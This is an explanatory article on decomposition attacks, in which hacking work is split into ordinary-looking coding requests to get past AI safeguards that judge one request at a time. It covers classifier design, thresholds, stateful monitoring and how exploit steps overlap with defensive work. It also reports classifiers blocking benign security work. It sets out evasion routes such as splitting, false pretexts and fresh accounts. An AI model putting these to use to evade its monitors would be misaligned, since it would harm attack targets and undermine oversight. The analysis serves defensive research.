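# Splitting offensive security work into ordinary coding requests, and the limits of AI safeguards that judge one request at a time

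## How AI safeguards judge cyber requests, and what splitting a task means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write and repair software, and much of the same skill is useful for breaking into it. The companies that offer these models to the public therefore try to withhold help with hacking. They rely heavily on request-level safeguards, which allow or block help based on one request or conversation, without the user's wider history.

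Attacks on software involve a lot of ordinary programming. If a model would refuse a request as a whole, a person may be able to divide the job into parts that each look harmless, ask for them separately and assemble the results. This is splitting, which research papers call a decomposition attack. How well a safeguard that judges one request at a time still protects against it depends on what the safeguard can detect.

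### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose an online shop's checkout page doesn't check whether the quantity a customer enters is below zero. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something its owner did not allow. If a customer orders minus three kettles and the shop credits money to his card, his order is an exploit, which means code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce the unauthorised behaviour. When the shop's engineer hears of the problem, she will probably place the same order on a test copy of the site to confirm that the total goes negative. Her test is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. After writing the patch (the repair, here a line that rejects quantities below one), she will run the test again to make sure that the patch works.

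The same request can be used for theft or for security testing, depending on who makes it, which system it targets and who gave permission. None of that is visible in the request itself. Security specialists use the term "dual use" for knowledge that is useful to both defenders and attackers.

Most real cases are harder for the attacker than the shop example. In a large program such as a web browser, a proof of concept often only crashes the program, and turning that crash into control of the machine takes a lot of specialised work. ExploitBench, a test whose results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5, divides this work into 16 measurable steps, from reaching the faulty code and reproducing the crash to running any code the attacker likes. A developer can therefore try to build a safeguard that allows the early steps and blocks the late ones.

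### The layers a request meets

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and has described its cyber safeguards layer by layer. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to everybody with its cyber safeguards on, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with those safeguards lifted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the latest pair, describes the same division.

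The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A model trained this way can consider everything in the conversation so far. Anthropic's reviewers observed this in transcripts where a simulated user asked for the components of an online influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already put together. The reviewers didn't report how often this happened, and the cases they described involved influence operations and violent extremism, not hacking. The requests were also all made in one conversation.

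The next safeguard screens the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which encode what it has extracted from the text. In Fable 5, a small detector called a probe reads these activations to screen all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the exchange goes to a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags requests or answers that look harmful. Exchanges that the probe doesn't flag never reach the classifier. For those that do, the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The probe probably runs first because it reuses numbers the model has to compute anyway, whereas running a second language model on all traffic would take much more computation.

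Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added imitations of the evasions that worried it most and attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools on its own, so the classifier can accumulate evidence over many steps. In ExploitBench, the model receives a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to build an exploit for it. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 of these undisguised attempts, after 27 turns on average. 10a Labs, an outside firm, spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) despite very similar classifiers, and failed. Its testers found that the classifiers responded not only to alarming words but also to the pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. Dividing a job within a single conversation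 may therefore help an attacker less than one would expect.

On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, rather than being refused, and the user is notified of the switch. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that fewer than 5% of sessions involve this fallback. Its value depends on the difference in skill between the two models. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so an attacker who ends up with Opus 4.8 loses most of the newer model's advantage. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, so a harmless-looking part of a larger job that isn't flagged gets effectively the strongest model's work.

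The remaining layers are slower. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to defend against attacks that span many requests. It would need these records less if its classifiers could recognise every attack in progress.

Access rules change the safeguards according to the user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming reported vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and the company aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. They must provide evidence such as professional certifications or an accreditation, and access covers at most 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access is for testing power grids and similar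 systems, and involves a joint review with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden in every tier, and members must accept data retention, with some exemptions.

OpenAI uses similar layers of defence. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published before releasing its Astra model, describes trained refusals, then classifiers, some of which also work on activations, then offline detection and action against abusers. On OpenAI's own cyber evasion tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearest difference from Anthropic's published design is in how OpenAI treats accounts. It applies a stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and its monitoring now takes in more context for high-risk users. OpenAI also says it has improved how the safeguards handle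 context across conversations. To that extent it has moved beyond judging one request at a time, though the announcement gave no figures for how much more abuse this catches. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also claims progress on cases where no request is explicit and the danger emerges from the broader context, but that claim is not specific to hacking.

OpenAI has a scheme called Daybreak for verified users. According to OpenAI, the Blue tier, which individuals can join, reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, and the Red tier, for approved organisations, does so on more models. With GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red makes a difference, and the looser setting applies to a request only if someone has switched it on. Neither tier removes every safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* introduced the scheme's forerunner, under which verified defenders met fewer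 refusals but safeguards still blocked malicious activity such as stealing passwords and other credentials.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier of this kind typically produces a score, something like an estimated probability of harm, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 15 of the 20 and also blocks 50 harmless requests. At a lower threshold, it catches 19 and blocks 400 harmless requests. The harmless requests it blocks are false positives, and the harmful ones it lets through are missed cases. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a better classifier or more information for it to use.

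Anthropic deliberately sets a low threshold for blocking requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic posted when the model returned after a June dispute over its safeguards, includes a diagram that arranges requests on a line from plainly benign through ambiguous to plainly harmful. The boundary for blocking falls inside the benign part. The requests between that boundary and the first ambiguous ones form the safety margin. They are probably harmless, but Anthropic blocks them so that fewer harmful requests get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it expected the false positives to frustrate users.

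The band also works as a buffer. A trick that shifts the classifier's judgement only a little may unlock only material in that band, which was probably harmless anyway. Whether a successful bypass is dangerous therefore depends on what it unlocked.

A user whose request is blocked can also hardly tell whether the classifier made a mistake or applied a margin its designers intended. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described encountering Anthropic's new guardrails in April 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.7. Helton asked Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to identify interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically at set points in a programmer's work. In response, Helton received a notice that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.

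Developers can move these boundaries after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which many fewer benign biology requests trigger the classifier. Anthropic has also published a list that sorts cyber tasks into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and it has already changed how it treats some of them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, says the company kept a wide margin but now lets everyone search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities. Searching compiled binaries, the machine-readable files produced from source code, stayed blocked because Anthropic considered attackers without access to the source more likely to need it. The classifier can't directly observe a person's intentions, so the file type serves as a rough proxy for them.

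### What splitting is, and what it is not

Splitting means dividing a task that a model would refuse into parts that each look harmless. It can work even if the classifier judges each request correctly, because each part can be a request that many programmers make for honest reasons. The harm comes from combining the parts, which the person can do elsewhere.

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The harmful request is present but disguised, so a classifier that misses it has made a mistake, and a better classifier could catch it. Developers can collect known jailbreaks and train against them. This does not work well against splitting, because a classifier trained to block the parts of a split task would learn to block ordinary programming.

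Usage is not settled, and some tests cover both. Anthropic counts pipelines of several models, and custom software built around a model, as jailbreaks. Its automated attacker, an AI model, could go back and try again after a block, so it could break a task into smaller chunks as a real attacker might. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. This large improvement counts against the idea that dividing a task defeats any filter. But the attacker could rephrase requests as well as divide them, so the figure doesn't show how much splitting achieves by itself.

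A user who gives a false pretext asks for the whole task but lies about themselves, for instance by claiming that the system's owner hired them to test it. For many security tasks, that authorisation is the deciding fact. Anthropic wrote that legitimate uses of the riskier dual-use techniques differ from harmful ones in who does the work and under what authorisation. A model cannot confirm a user's authorisation from the text of a conversation, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another of its models, Claude Opus 5. Checking identities is the obvious way to counter a pretext, but a person who splits a task may never need to make any such claim.

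In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them while working for an innocent user. With splitting, the attacker is the user, and a record of that user's requests might reveal what no single request does. An attacker can combine these methods, for example by attaching a pretext to each part of a split task.

Some steps of an attack may have no everyday counterpart, and a filter that judges single requests can still catch those. Even if every step looks ordinary and the filter catches nothing, the attacker has to know how to divide the job and fit the answers together, and may gain little by doing so. The measure that matters is misuse uplift, which is how much more of a harmful task an attacker completes with the guarded model than with the unguarded tools already available.

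## Theory: what a filter can know from one request

Splitting can succeed even against a classifier that makes no mistakes, because no single request contains the information the classifier would need. Researchers have used definitions, proofs and simple probability to work out how much protection such a classifier can still provide.

### A harmful aim and its parts

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define splitting in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. A user with a harmful aim, h, sends a sequence of k requests, q₁ to qₖ. The sequence is a decomposition attack if the requests together are enough to achieve h but none of them achieves it alone. In the harmful tasks used in the paper, k ranged from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.

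*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the structure with a harmless case. Someone planning a robot asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions don't resemble one another and no single answer yields a robot, but together the answers help to build one. In the paper's formal model, a "composer", either a person or another AI model, combines the answers outside the guarded service. The risk is the probability that the combination is in a set of forbidden results.

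*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. The service must refuse the task when asked directly, the attacker's own model must be unable to complete it alone, and each part must be a request the service should allow on its own. The second condition ties the definition to misuse uplift because it excludes tasks for which the attacker didn't need the guarded model.

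Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues described the idea before these definitions existed, in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They credit Isaac Asimov with a fictional precedent in which several robots each perform an innocent-looking act and a human ends up poisoned. They argue that a filter can check whether each text is permissible, but the plan that connects the texts never passes through it. They concede that the user has to know the plan already or find it out. For instance, any forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a person who could ask for the letters in the right order would already have the text.

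### Identical requests from defenders and attackers

If an engineer checking a repair and an attacker send a model exactly the same words, a filter that receives only those words reaches the same decision for both. Adding randomness doesn't help, since both senders then face the same chance of being blocked. Even a perfect filter could infer from the text, at most, what share of the people who send it would misuse the answer.

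Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, adopts this view. It asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its responses are "more like policies than individual choices". Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would cause harm. Others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. Anthropic suggests that this way of thinking can also help when users split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. It can, but a policy of refusing a piece also refuses it to everyone who wants it for honest work.

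In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that controls inside the model will either block too much beneficial use or fail against capable adversaries, though they grant that such controls hinder casual ones. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud.

A service can also block only some of the requests it can't tell apart, and Sun and colleagues calculated the resulting tradeoff between stopping attackers and refusing ordinary users. Suppose that for each attacker who requests one necessary part of a harmful task, ten ordinary users request the same thing, with nothing to distinguish the eleven. To halve the attacker's chance of getting that part, the service must block half of all such requests, including an average of five honest ones for each attack. To stop the attacker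 completely, it must block all ten honest requests too. Analyzing the text more carefully can't improve this tradeoff.

But the defender has to block only one necessary part of a task, and can choose the part that the fewest honest people request. In a set of 91 programming tasks, with 11,393 ordinary requests for the same functions, blocking the least requested part of every task would have blocked 17.5% of the ordinary requests. Disrupting a quarter of the tasks would have blocked 2.2%. These percentages assume that the filter always identifies the requested function correctly, and they depend on how the experimenters assembled the set, so they don't predict how many ordinary requests would be blocked in real traffic. They do show that the number depends heavily on how common the task's rarest part is. It may be small if one step is unusual, but it is large if every step is a common programming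 job.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some specially constructed models, no filter much weaker than the model can recognise every harmful prompt. Their proof concerns harmful prompts that are disguised rather than split across requests.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

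Even if harmful requests do look different from ordinary ones, most of a filter's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million requests come from attackers, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

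Security researchers met this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied it to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and he expected the person on duty to stop paying attention. Pramod and colleagues accept the same constraint when they score monitors by how much misuse they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their ceiling of 10% would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day in Axelsson's office.

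A filter can still protect well when most of its alarms are false. The one in the example stops 90% of the attackers' requests. If an alarm only sends the request to a weaker model, a developer may accept inconveniencing 100,000 users. Anthropic made a similar decision when it launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin. The same error rate would be very hard to defend if each alarm led to a closed account or a human investigation.

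Splitting hurts the filter more than the low base rate does. If the parts of a split task look exactly like ordinary requests, the filter flags them at the ordinary rate, so it catches 1% of them instead of 90%. Only 10 of its about 100,000 alarms are then correct. That is one in 10,000, the same as the proportion of attackers' requests in the traffic, so the filter does no better than picking requests at random.

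### What earlier requests add

One response to weak alarms is to wait for more of them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, which also concerns conventional alarm systems, notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Stateful monitoring of AI models is based on similar reasoning. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender who records each account's requests and answers, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

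Suppose there is one attacker for every 10,000 honest users, so the odds that a given user is an attacker start at 1 to 10,000. Each independent request multiplies those odds by how much likelier an attacker is to send it than an honest user is. If an attacker is twice as likely to send each of seven requests, the odds rise to 128 (2⁷) to 10,000, a probability of about 1.3%. If attackers and honest users are equally likely to send each request, the odds stay at 1 to 10,000 however many requests arrive.

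| How much likelier each request is from an attacker | Probability of an attacker after seven requests | Requests needed to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.01% | Never |
| 1.1 times | 0.02% | 97 |
| 2 times | 1.3% | 14 |
| 3 times | 18% | 9 |
| 5 times | 89% | 6 |

Small differences in the strength of each clue change the result a lot. At a probability of 1.3%, there are about 78 honest users for every attacker, which might justify a closer look but hardly a ban. If each clue were five times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user, the same seven requests together would be strong evidence of an attacker, although no single request on its own would raise the probability above 0.05%.

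All of this assumes that the monitor receives the seven requests as one person's history. Sun and colleagues proved that when a service can't tell which requests belong together, and honest users' accounts look no different from an attacker's, history gives it no advantage over judging each request on its own. The service does better if honest users keep recognisable accounts, because an unfamiliar account is then a clue, but that advantage disappears if the attacker can keep trying after each block. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs something beyond the text, such as reliable identification or a cost for opening new accounts.

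### When requests are related

The multiplication in the table is valid only if requests are independent, meaning that among attackers, and separately among honest users, one request doesn't make another more or less likely. Real programmers' requests aren't independent, because programmers work on projects and ask related questions in clusters.

Suppose attackers are twice as likely as other users to ask a certain question about network traffic, but everyone who asks it goes on to ask the same six follow-up questions. The first question doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, to 1 in 5,000, and the follow-ups add no evidence. A monitor that doubled the odds for each of the seven questions would overstate them by a factor of 64, and nearly all the people it wrongly suspected would be network engineers.

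Dependence between requests can also help the monitor. In the robot example, suppose the monitor is looking for people who are building a robot. Of the builders, 10% ask about all three topics and the rest ask about none. Everyone else has a 10% chance of asking about each topic, independently of the other topics. Any single question is then equally likely from both groups, so it doesn't change the odds that the user is a builder. But 10% of builders ask all three questions, compared with only 0.1% of other users, so the full set raises the odds a hundredfold. The rule that neutral requests never change the odds therefore fails once the requests are related. The formal definition also gives some reason to expect evidence in the combination, because it places the harm there.

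The strength of this evidence depends on how many other users ask about the same combination. If 5% of them also ask about all three topics, perhaps because they repair electric bicycles, the hundredfold rise shrinks to a doubling. *TwinGate (2026)*, which proposes a monitor for mixed traffic, includes this difficulty in its formal model. In that model, most requests are benign, some of the benign ones are related because they serve the same purpose, and the monitor has to let those related requests through too.

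Security work is hard to judge because an engineer confirming a vulnerability and an attacker who wants to use it may need much the same steps, at least up to the proof of concept. Until then, even a complete record of the user's requests may not show which one the user is.

### Leakage, and what it costs to limit it

A safeguard could limit how much dangerous knowledge anyone can extract, instead of checking who the user is. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, worked out what that would require. They measure an attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after a set of exchanges with the model. The leakage is the final belief multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial belief. An attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% gains about 1.98 units, while one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% gains about 0.02. Both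 became nine times as confident, but the second gain counts for less because that attacker still knows almost nothing useful.

The safeguard in their account caps the expected leakage of each exchange at a small amount, ε. Over k exchanges, the total can reach k times ε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. Under the simplest assumptions that term is zero, so holding the total to 1 over a hundred exchanges requires a cap of 0.01 on each. If the number of exchanges is unlimited, no fixed cap per exchange is small enough to guarantee safety.

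Tightening the cap hurts honest users. A further theorem shows that the benefit an honest user can draw from an answer is at most ε plus two other terms. The first is large when the honest question remains open even for someone who knows the forbidden answer. The second is large when the exchange pushes an attacker towards a belief that the developer doesn't mind him holding. If a user asks about page layout, the cap can reduce the benefit very little, because the useful answer is unrelated to the dangerous one. But if the user asks whether a particular flaw is real, the two answers may be nearly the same, and the user then gets hardly more than the cap allows an attacker.

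This is the clearest statement of why safety and usefulness conflict in dual-use work, but it fits programming imperfectly. It measures what a person learns, while much of what a coding assistant provides is labour. A skilled attacker who could have written every function himself learns nothing from the model's answers but saves weeks of work. For a beginner, the measure may instead overstate the help, since he can learn a good deal about the parts and still fail to produce anything that runs.

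Improvements in the general model also affect both kinds of user. Liao and colleagues proved that the risk from a deployed model's combined answers differs by at most √(kΔ/2) from the risk if the model imitated its training data perfectly. Here k is the number of questions, and Δ measures how far the model's answers to permitted questions fall short of perfect imitation. As Δ shrinks, the deployed model's risk approaches the risk from whatever dangerous combinations the data already supports. The theorem doesn't imply that every larger model is riskier, and it may constrain very little for realistic answers. A shortfall of only 0.01 per token (a word or part of one) gives a Δ of 3 over a 300-token answer. With seven questions, the bound is then about 3.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

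### Databases and classified files

Combining harmless pieces of information to reveal a secret is a familiar problem outside AI. A statistical database may release totals but refuse individual records. If it gives the total pay of a department's 40 employees, and then the total for the 39 who joined before this year, subtracting the second from the first reveals the newcomer's salary, even though both answers complied with the rule. Similarly, American officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them does alone. Officials can do this because they can examine all the items together, whereas a filter that handles one request at a time has only that request to judge.

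Glukhov and colleagues compare AI safety to data privacy. Early attempts to protect people in published data removed names and other identifiers, but failed because outsiders could combine what remained with other information. Differential privacy later added a controlled amount of random noise to the data or the answers, so that no one person's record noticeably affects the result. Its guarantee takes repeated questions into account. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in AI safety.

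The remedy doesn't transfer easily to code. A total that is off by half a percent is still useful to an economist, but a function with a small random error may be useless to everyone, including the engineer who needed it for a repair. A database also usually has a definable secret, such as one person's salary, but developers can't list in advance every harmful program that someone might assemble from ordinary parts.

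### How much context a filter really has

The most pessimistic results above assume a filter that sees only one short message. Many filters see the whole conversation, and results on long exploit tasks showed that Fable 5's classifiers can accumulate evidence over dozens of turns. Pramod and colleagues apply their definition to this setting, with all k requests in one transcript. The theory still holds, but the filter can now judge everything in one conversation as a single item, and the missing fact is whatever lies in other conversations. Timing is difficult even when the filter sees every request. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first alarm falls between the AI agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the aim, since an earlier alarm would interrupt work that may still be innocent and a later one can't undo the harm.

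A filter could also take the user's explanation into account. Anthropic tells its model that unverified reasons can still make a benign reading more or less likely. *Open Problems with Claude's Constitution*, a critical commentary on that document, replies that people discover and share the explanations that work, so in the long run only signals that are hard to fake deserve trust. A claim to be a nurse is good evidence until impostors learn to make it, and then its likelihood ratio drifts towards one. The commentary would give more weight to a long chat history consistent with being a nurse. Memory can therefore clear honest users as well as expose attackers. However, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that giving a model extensive personal information to judge intent creates a new target for data theft.

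The assumption that the parts look perfectly ordinary is also an idealisation. Brown and colleagues call the parts benign-looking, but when they had a small model split forbidden biology questions, GPT-5 answered only about 48% of the parts. This suggests that many kept some trace of their purpose. Splitting more finely made the parts look more benign, but it also leaves the attacker more to assemble, as Glukhov's alphabet example showed.

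## Task analysis: where exploit work looks like ordinary programming and where it does not

Whether a safeguard can catch a split task depends on what the parts are. Blocking a part that honest programmers seldom need does little harm, but a safeguard has to allow the parts they need every week. Much of the work behind an exploit is everyday programming of this sort, particularly in the early stages.

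### From a suspected flaw to a tested repair

An engineer dealing with a vulnerability finds a possible flaw, confirms it is real, ranks it against other work and repairs it. An exploit developer starts the same way but wants a different result.

| Work | What a defender does | What an exploit developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Looks for places where the program trusts input it should check | Looks for the same places |
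| Understanding a crash | Traces it to the faulty line in order to correct it | Traces it to the faulty line, then asks whether it offers any control over the program |
| Reproducing a fault | Builds a small input that triggers it on a test copy | Builds much the same input |
| Ranking flaws | Asks which systems are affected and how bad the damage could be | Asks the same, to decide whether a flaw is worth the effort |
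| Repairing | Writes the patch | Studies other people's patches to learn what they fixed |
| Testing the repair | Runs the proof of concept again and hopes it fails | Runs it again and hopes it still works |
| Making an attack reliable | Rarely needs to | May spend most of the effort here |

The overlap is clearest when diagnosing a crash. A program often crashes because it tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use and the operating system stops it. To find the cause, an engineer and an exploit developer both need to know which input triggered the crash, which line of code was running and what the program had in memory at the time. The engineer then works out what the program should have done instead, while the exploit developer looks for what else an attacker could make it do.

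A published patch reveals where the flaw was, even though writing one looks like the most clearly defensive job in the table. Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build exploits from a public vulnerability report or a security patch, which puts everyone who hasn't yet installed the patch at risk. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the general overlap between defensive and offensive work as the reason the company's widely available models block most cyber work.

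### Why defenders want a proof of concept

A suspected flaw may not matter if an attacker has no practical way to reach the faulty code, if the flaw depends on a rare configuration, or if it does not allow the action the developers fear. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, gives these reasons in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. He considers it almost impossible to confirm the danger without trying to reproduce the fault. A controlled attack also shows how urgent the repair is, and repeating it afterwards shows whether the repair works.

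Escape, a security company that has joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes for verified users, says that asking a model to find a broken authorisation check and prove it is exploitable describes an attack, but that a defender who wants to fix the flaw first would make the same request.

Ranking has become more of a burden as models find more flaws. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software early access to a Mythos model. Cloudflare, one of the partners, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. People still need time to check, rank and patch these flaws. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were already swamped with poor AI-generated bug reports, and they asked Anthropic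 to slow down its disclosures. A working proof of concept saves maintainers some of that time because they can watch the fault happen instead of debating whether it could.

People who run software that others wrote have a similar need. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer complains that Claude won't help check whether attackers could adapt newly published proof-of-concept exploits for popular components to work against the engineer's own service. This is a single angry account, but such checks are a normal part of running a website that holds personal data.

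Defenders don't always need a proof of concept. If a repair takes one line, an engineer can usually apply it without proving that the flaw is exploitable. And a failed proof of concept doesn't show that a system is safe, since a better one might succeed. Defenders need the proof most when a repair is expensive or risky, or when they have more suspected flaws than people to fix them.

### Where the paths part

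How much work it takes to turn a proof of concept into a usable attack depends on the flaw. If an online shop accepts an order for minus three kettles, no further work is needed, because a thief could place the same order that an engineer used to test for the flaw.

The distance was much greater for PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, that became public on 21 October 2026. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cited a count of more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions, against about a million with the fix. Several large companies saw a surge in attempted attacks, but dozens of experts said that none had succeeded and that most of the available proofs of concept worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」汎用的なRCEは当面困難との分析* (2026) reported that many of the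 proofs of concept examined by the security company CrowdStrike only crashed the program, and that a real attack would have needed adjusting to the PHP version, its settings and the environment it ran in.

Many attempts failed because of address space layout randomisation, a protection that puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory. The research company VulnCheck developed a way around it. Spencer McIntyre, its director of exploit development, told Greig that this was "far from trivial" and that his team knew of no other public or commercial exploit that did the same. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported confirmed exploitation but still no mass attacks.

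Reliability also matters less to an attacker targeting one company, who can adjust an exploit to that company's servers, than to one who wants to infect a million machines and needs the exploit to work almost everywhere. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert at Expel, told Greig that the memory protection hinders mass attacks but is not a significant barrier to exploitation itself.

Most administrators had no reason to do any of this work because they could install the fix, as McIntyre and others urged. VulnCheck did have a defensive reason, because its result let it warn people that the protection wouldn't hold for long. Some people therefore develop reliable exploits for honest reasons, but this is specialist work that ordinary programmers don't normally do.

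Serious attacks often chain several flaws, because each gives the attacker only part of what he wants. An attacker who controls one component of a browser, for example, may still be confined to it. An engineer can repair any one of these flaws without knowing about the others. Defenders have to consider combinations when they rank vulnerabilities, but recognising that a chain is possible takes far less work than building one. Security NEXT, for instance, reported a warning that attackers might combine PHP2Shell with another flaw already being exploited.

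The work that follows a break-in has even less to do with repairing software. The attacker tries to avoid detection by security products, sends instructions to the compromised machines (command and control), collects passwords, and moves to other machines on the same network (lateral movement). He may also copy data out (exfiltration). Some of the programming resembles legitimate work, since companies also manage their own laptops remotely and send backups to outside servers, but an honest administrator has no need to hide this from the owner of the machines. These stages are hard to present as routine work more because of the concealment and lack of consent than because of anything unusual in the code.

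### Where Anthropic draws the line

When Fable 5 returned after the June dispute, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers should distinguish. The second includes penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malicious software, evading defences, command and control, exfiltration of stolen data | Block all of it |
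| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, attacks on passwords, lateral movement, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
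| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, apart from false positives |

These categories broadly match the division between shared and specialised work. Debugging and repair are benign, most searches for flaws are low-risk, and nearly everything after a break-in is high-risk or prohibited. Anthropic allows some vulnerability finding, even though it also helps attackers, because it accepts the security community's long-held view that publishing flaws helps defenders more.

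Anthropic used more than one test to sort the items, however. It prohibits activities that offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. It judges high-risk activities by who does the work and with whose permission. For vulnerability finding, the category depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw.

A classifier cannot easily compare a model with its rivals. The same request to search the same file can carry different risks, depending on how subtle a flaw the model finds and what competing models can do that month. The request contains neither fact. The answer may reveal how subtle the flaw is, but what competing models can do changes with every new release. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before anyone else would have helped an attacker a great deal, but finding it today gives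 him nothing because every scanner detects it.

The four categories don't list reproducing a fault separately. It lies somewhere between debugging, which is benign, and exploit development, which is high-risk. Anthropic gave clearer guidance later, in October, when it told users that the classifiers on its general models might interrupt "exploit validation" and directed professionals whose work was blocked to the verification programme. Even the lowest tier of that programme covers confirming vulnerabilities. An unverified defender therefore can't count on the general models for help with reproducing a fault, a step that Anley considers indispensable.

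The list describes what Anthropic intends, and the classifiers have not always followed it. It counts reverse engineering of malware as benign, but the October guidance warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis too. Secure coding is the first item in the benign category, yet SC Media reported in June that, according to the security veteran Matt Suiche, even asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" set off its safeguards. Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified also counts as benign, but in November techtipsy described a case in which Claude Code found a security problem with a one-line fix and the safeguards then stopped the work.

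Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, including evading defences and exfiltrating data. It prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

In September, Anthropic began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. Opus 5 had permitted such searches since July, according to the security vendor MindFort. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that users still may not develop exploits for the vulnerabilities they find. Partly because Fable 5.1 allowed these searches, Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code than they had with Fable 5. Requests for penetration testing and exploit generation still went to an Opus model.

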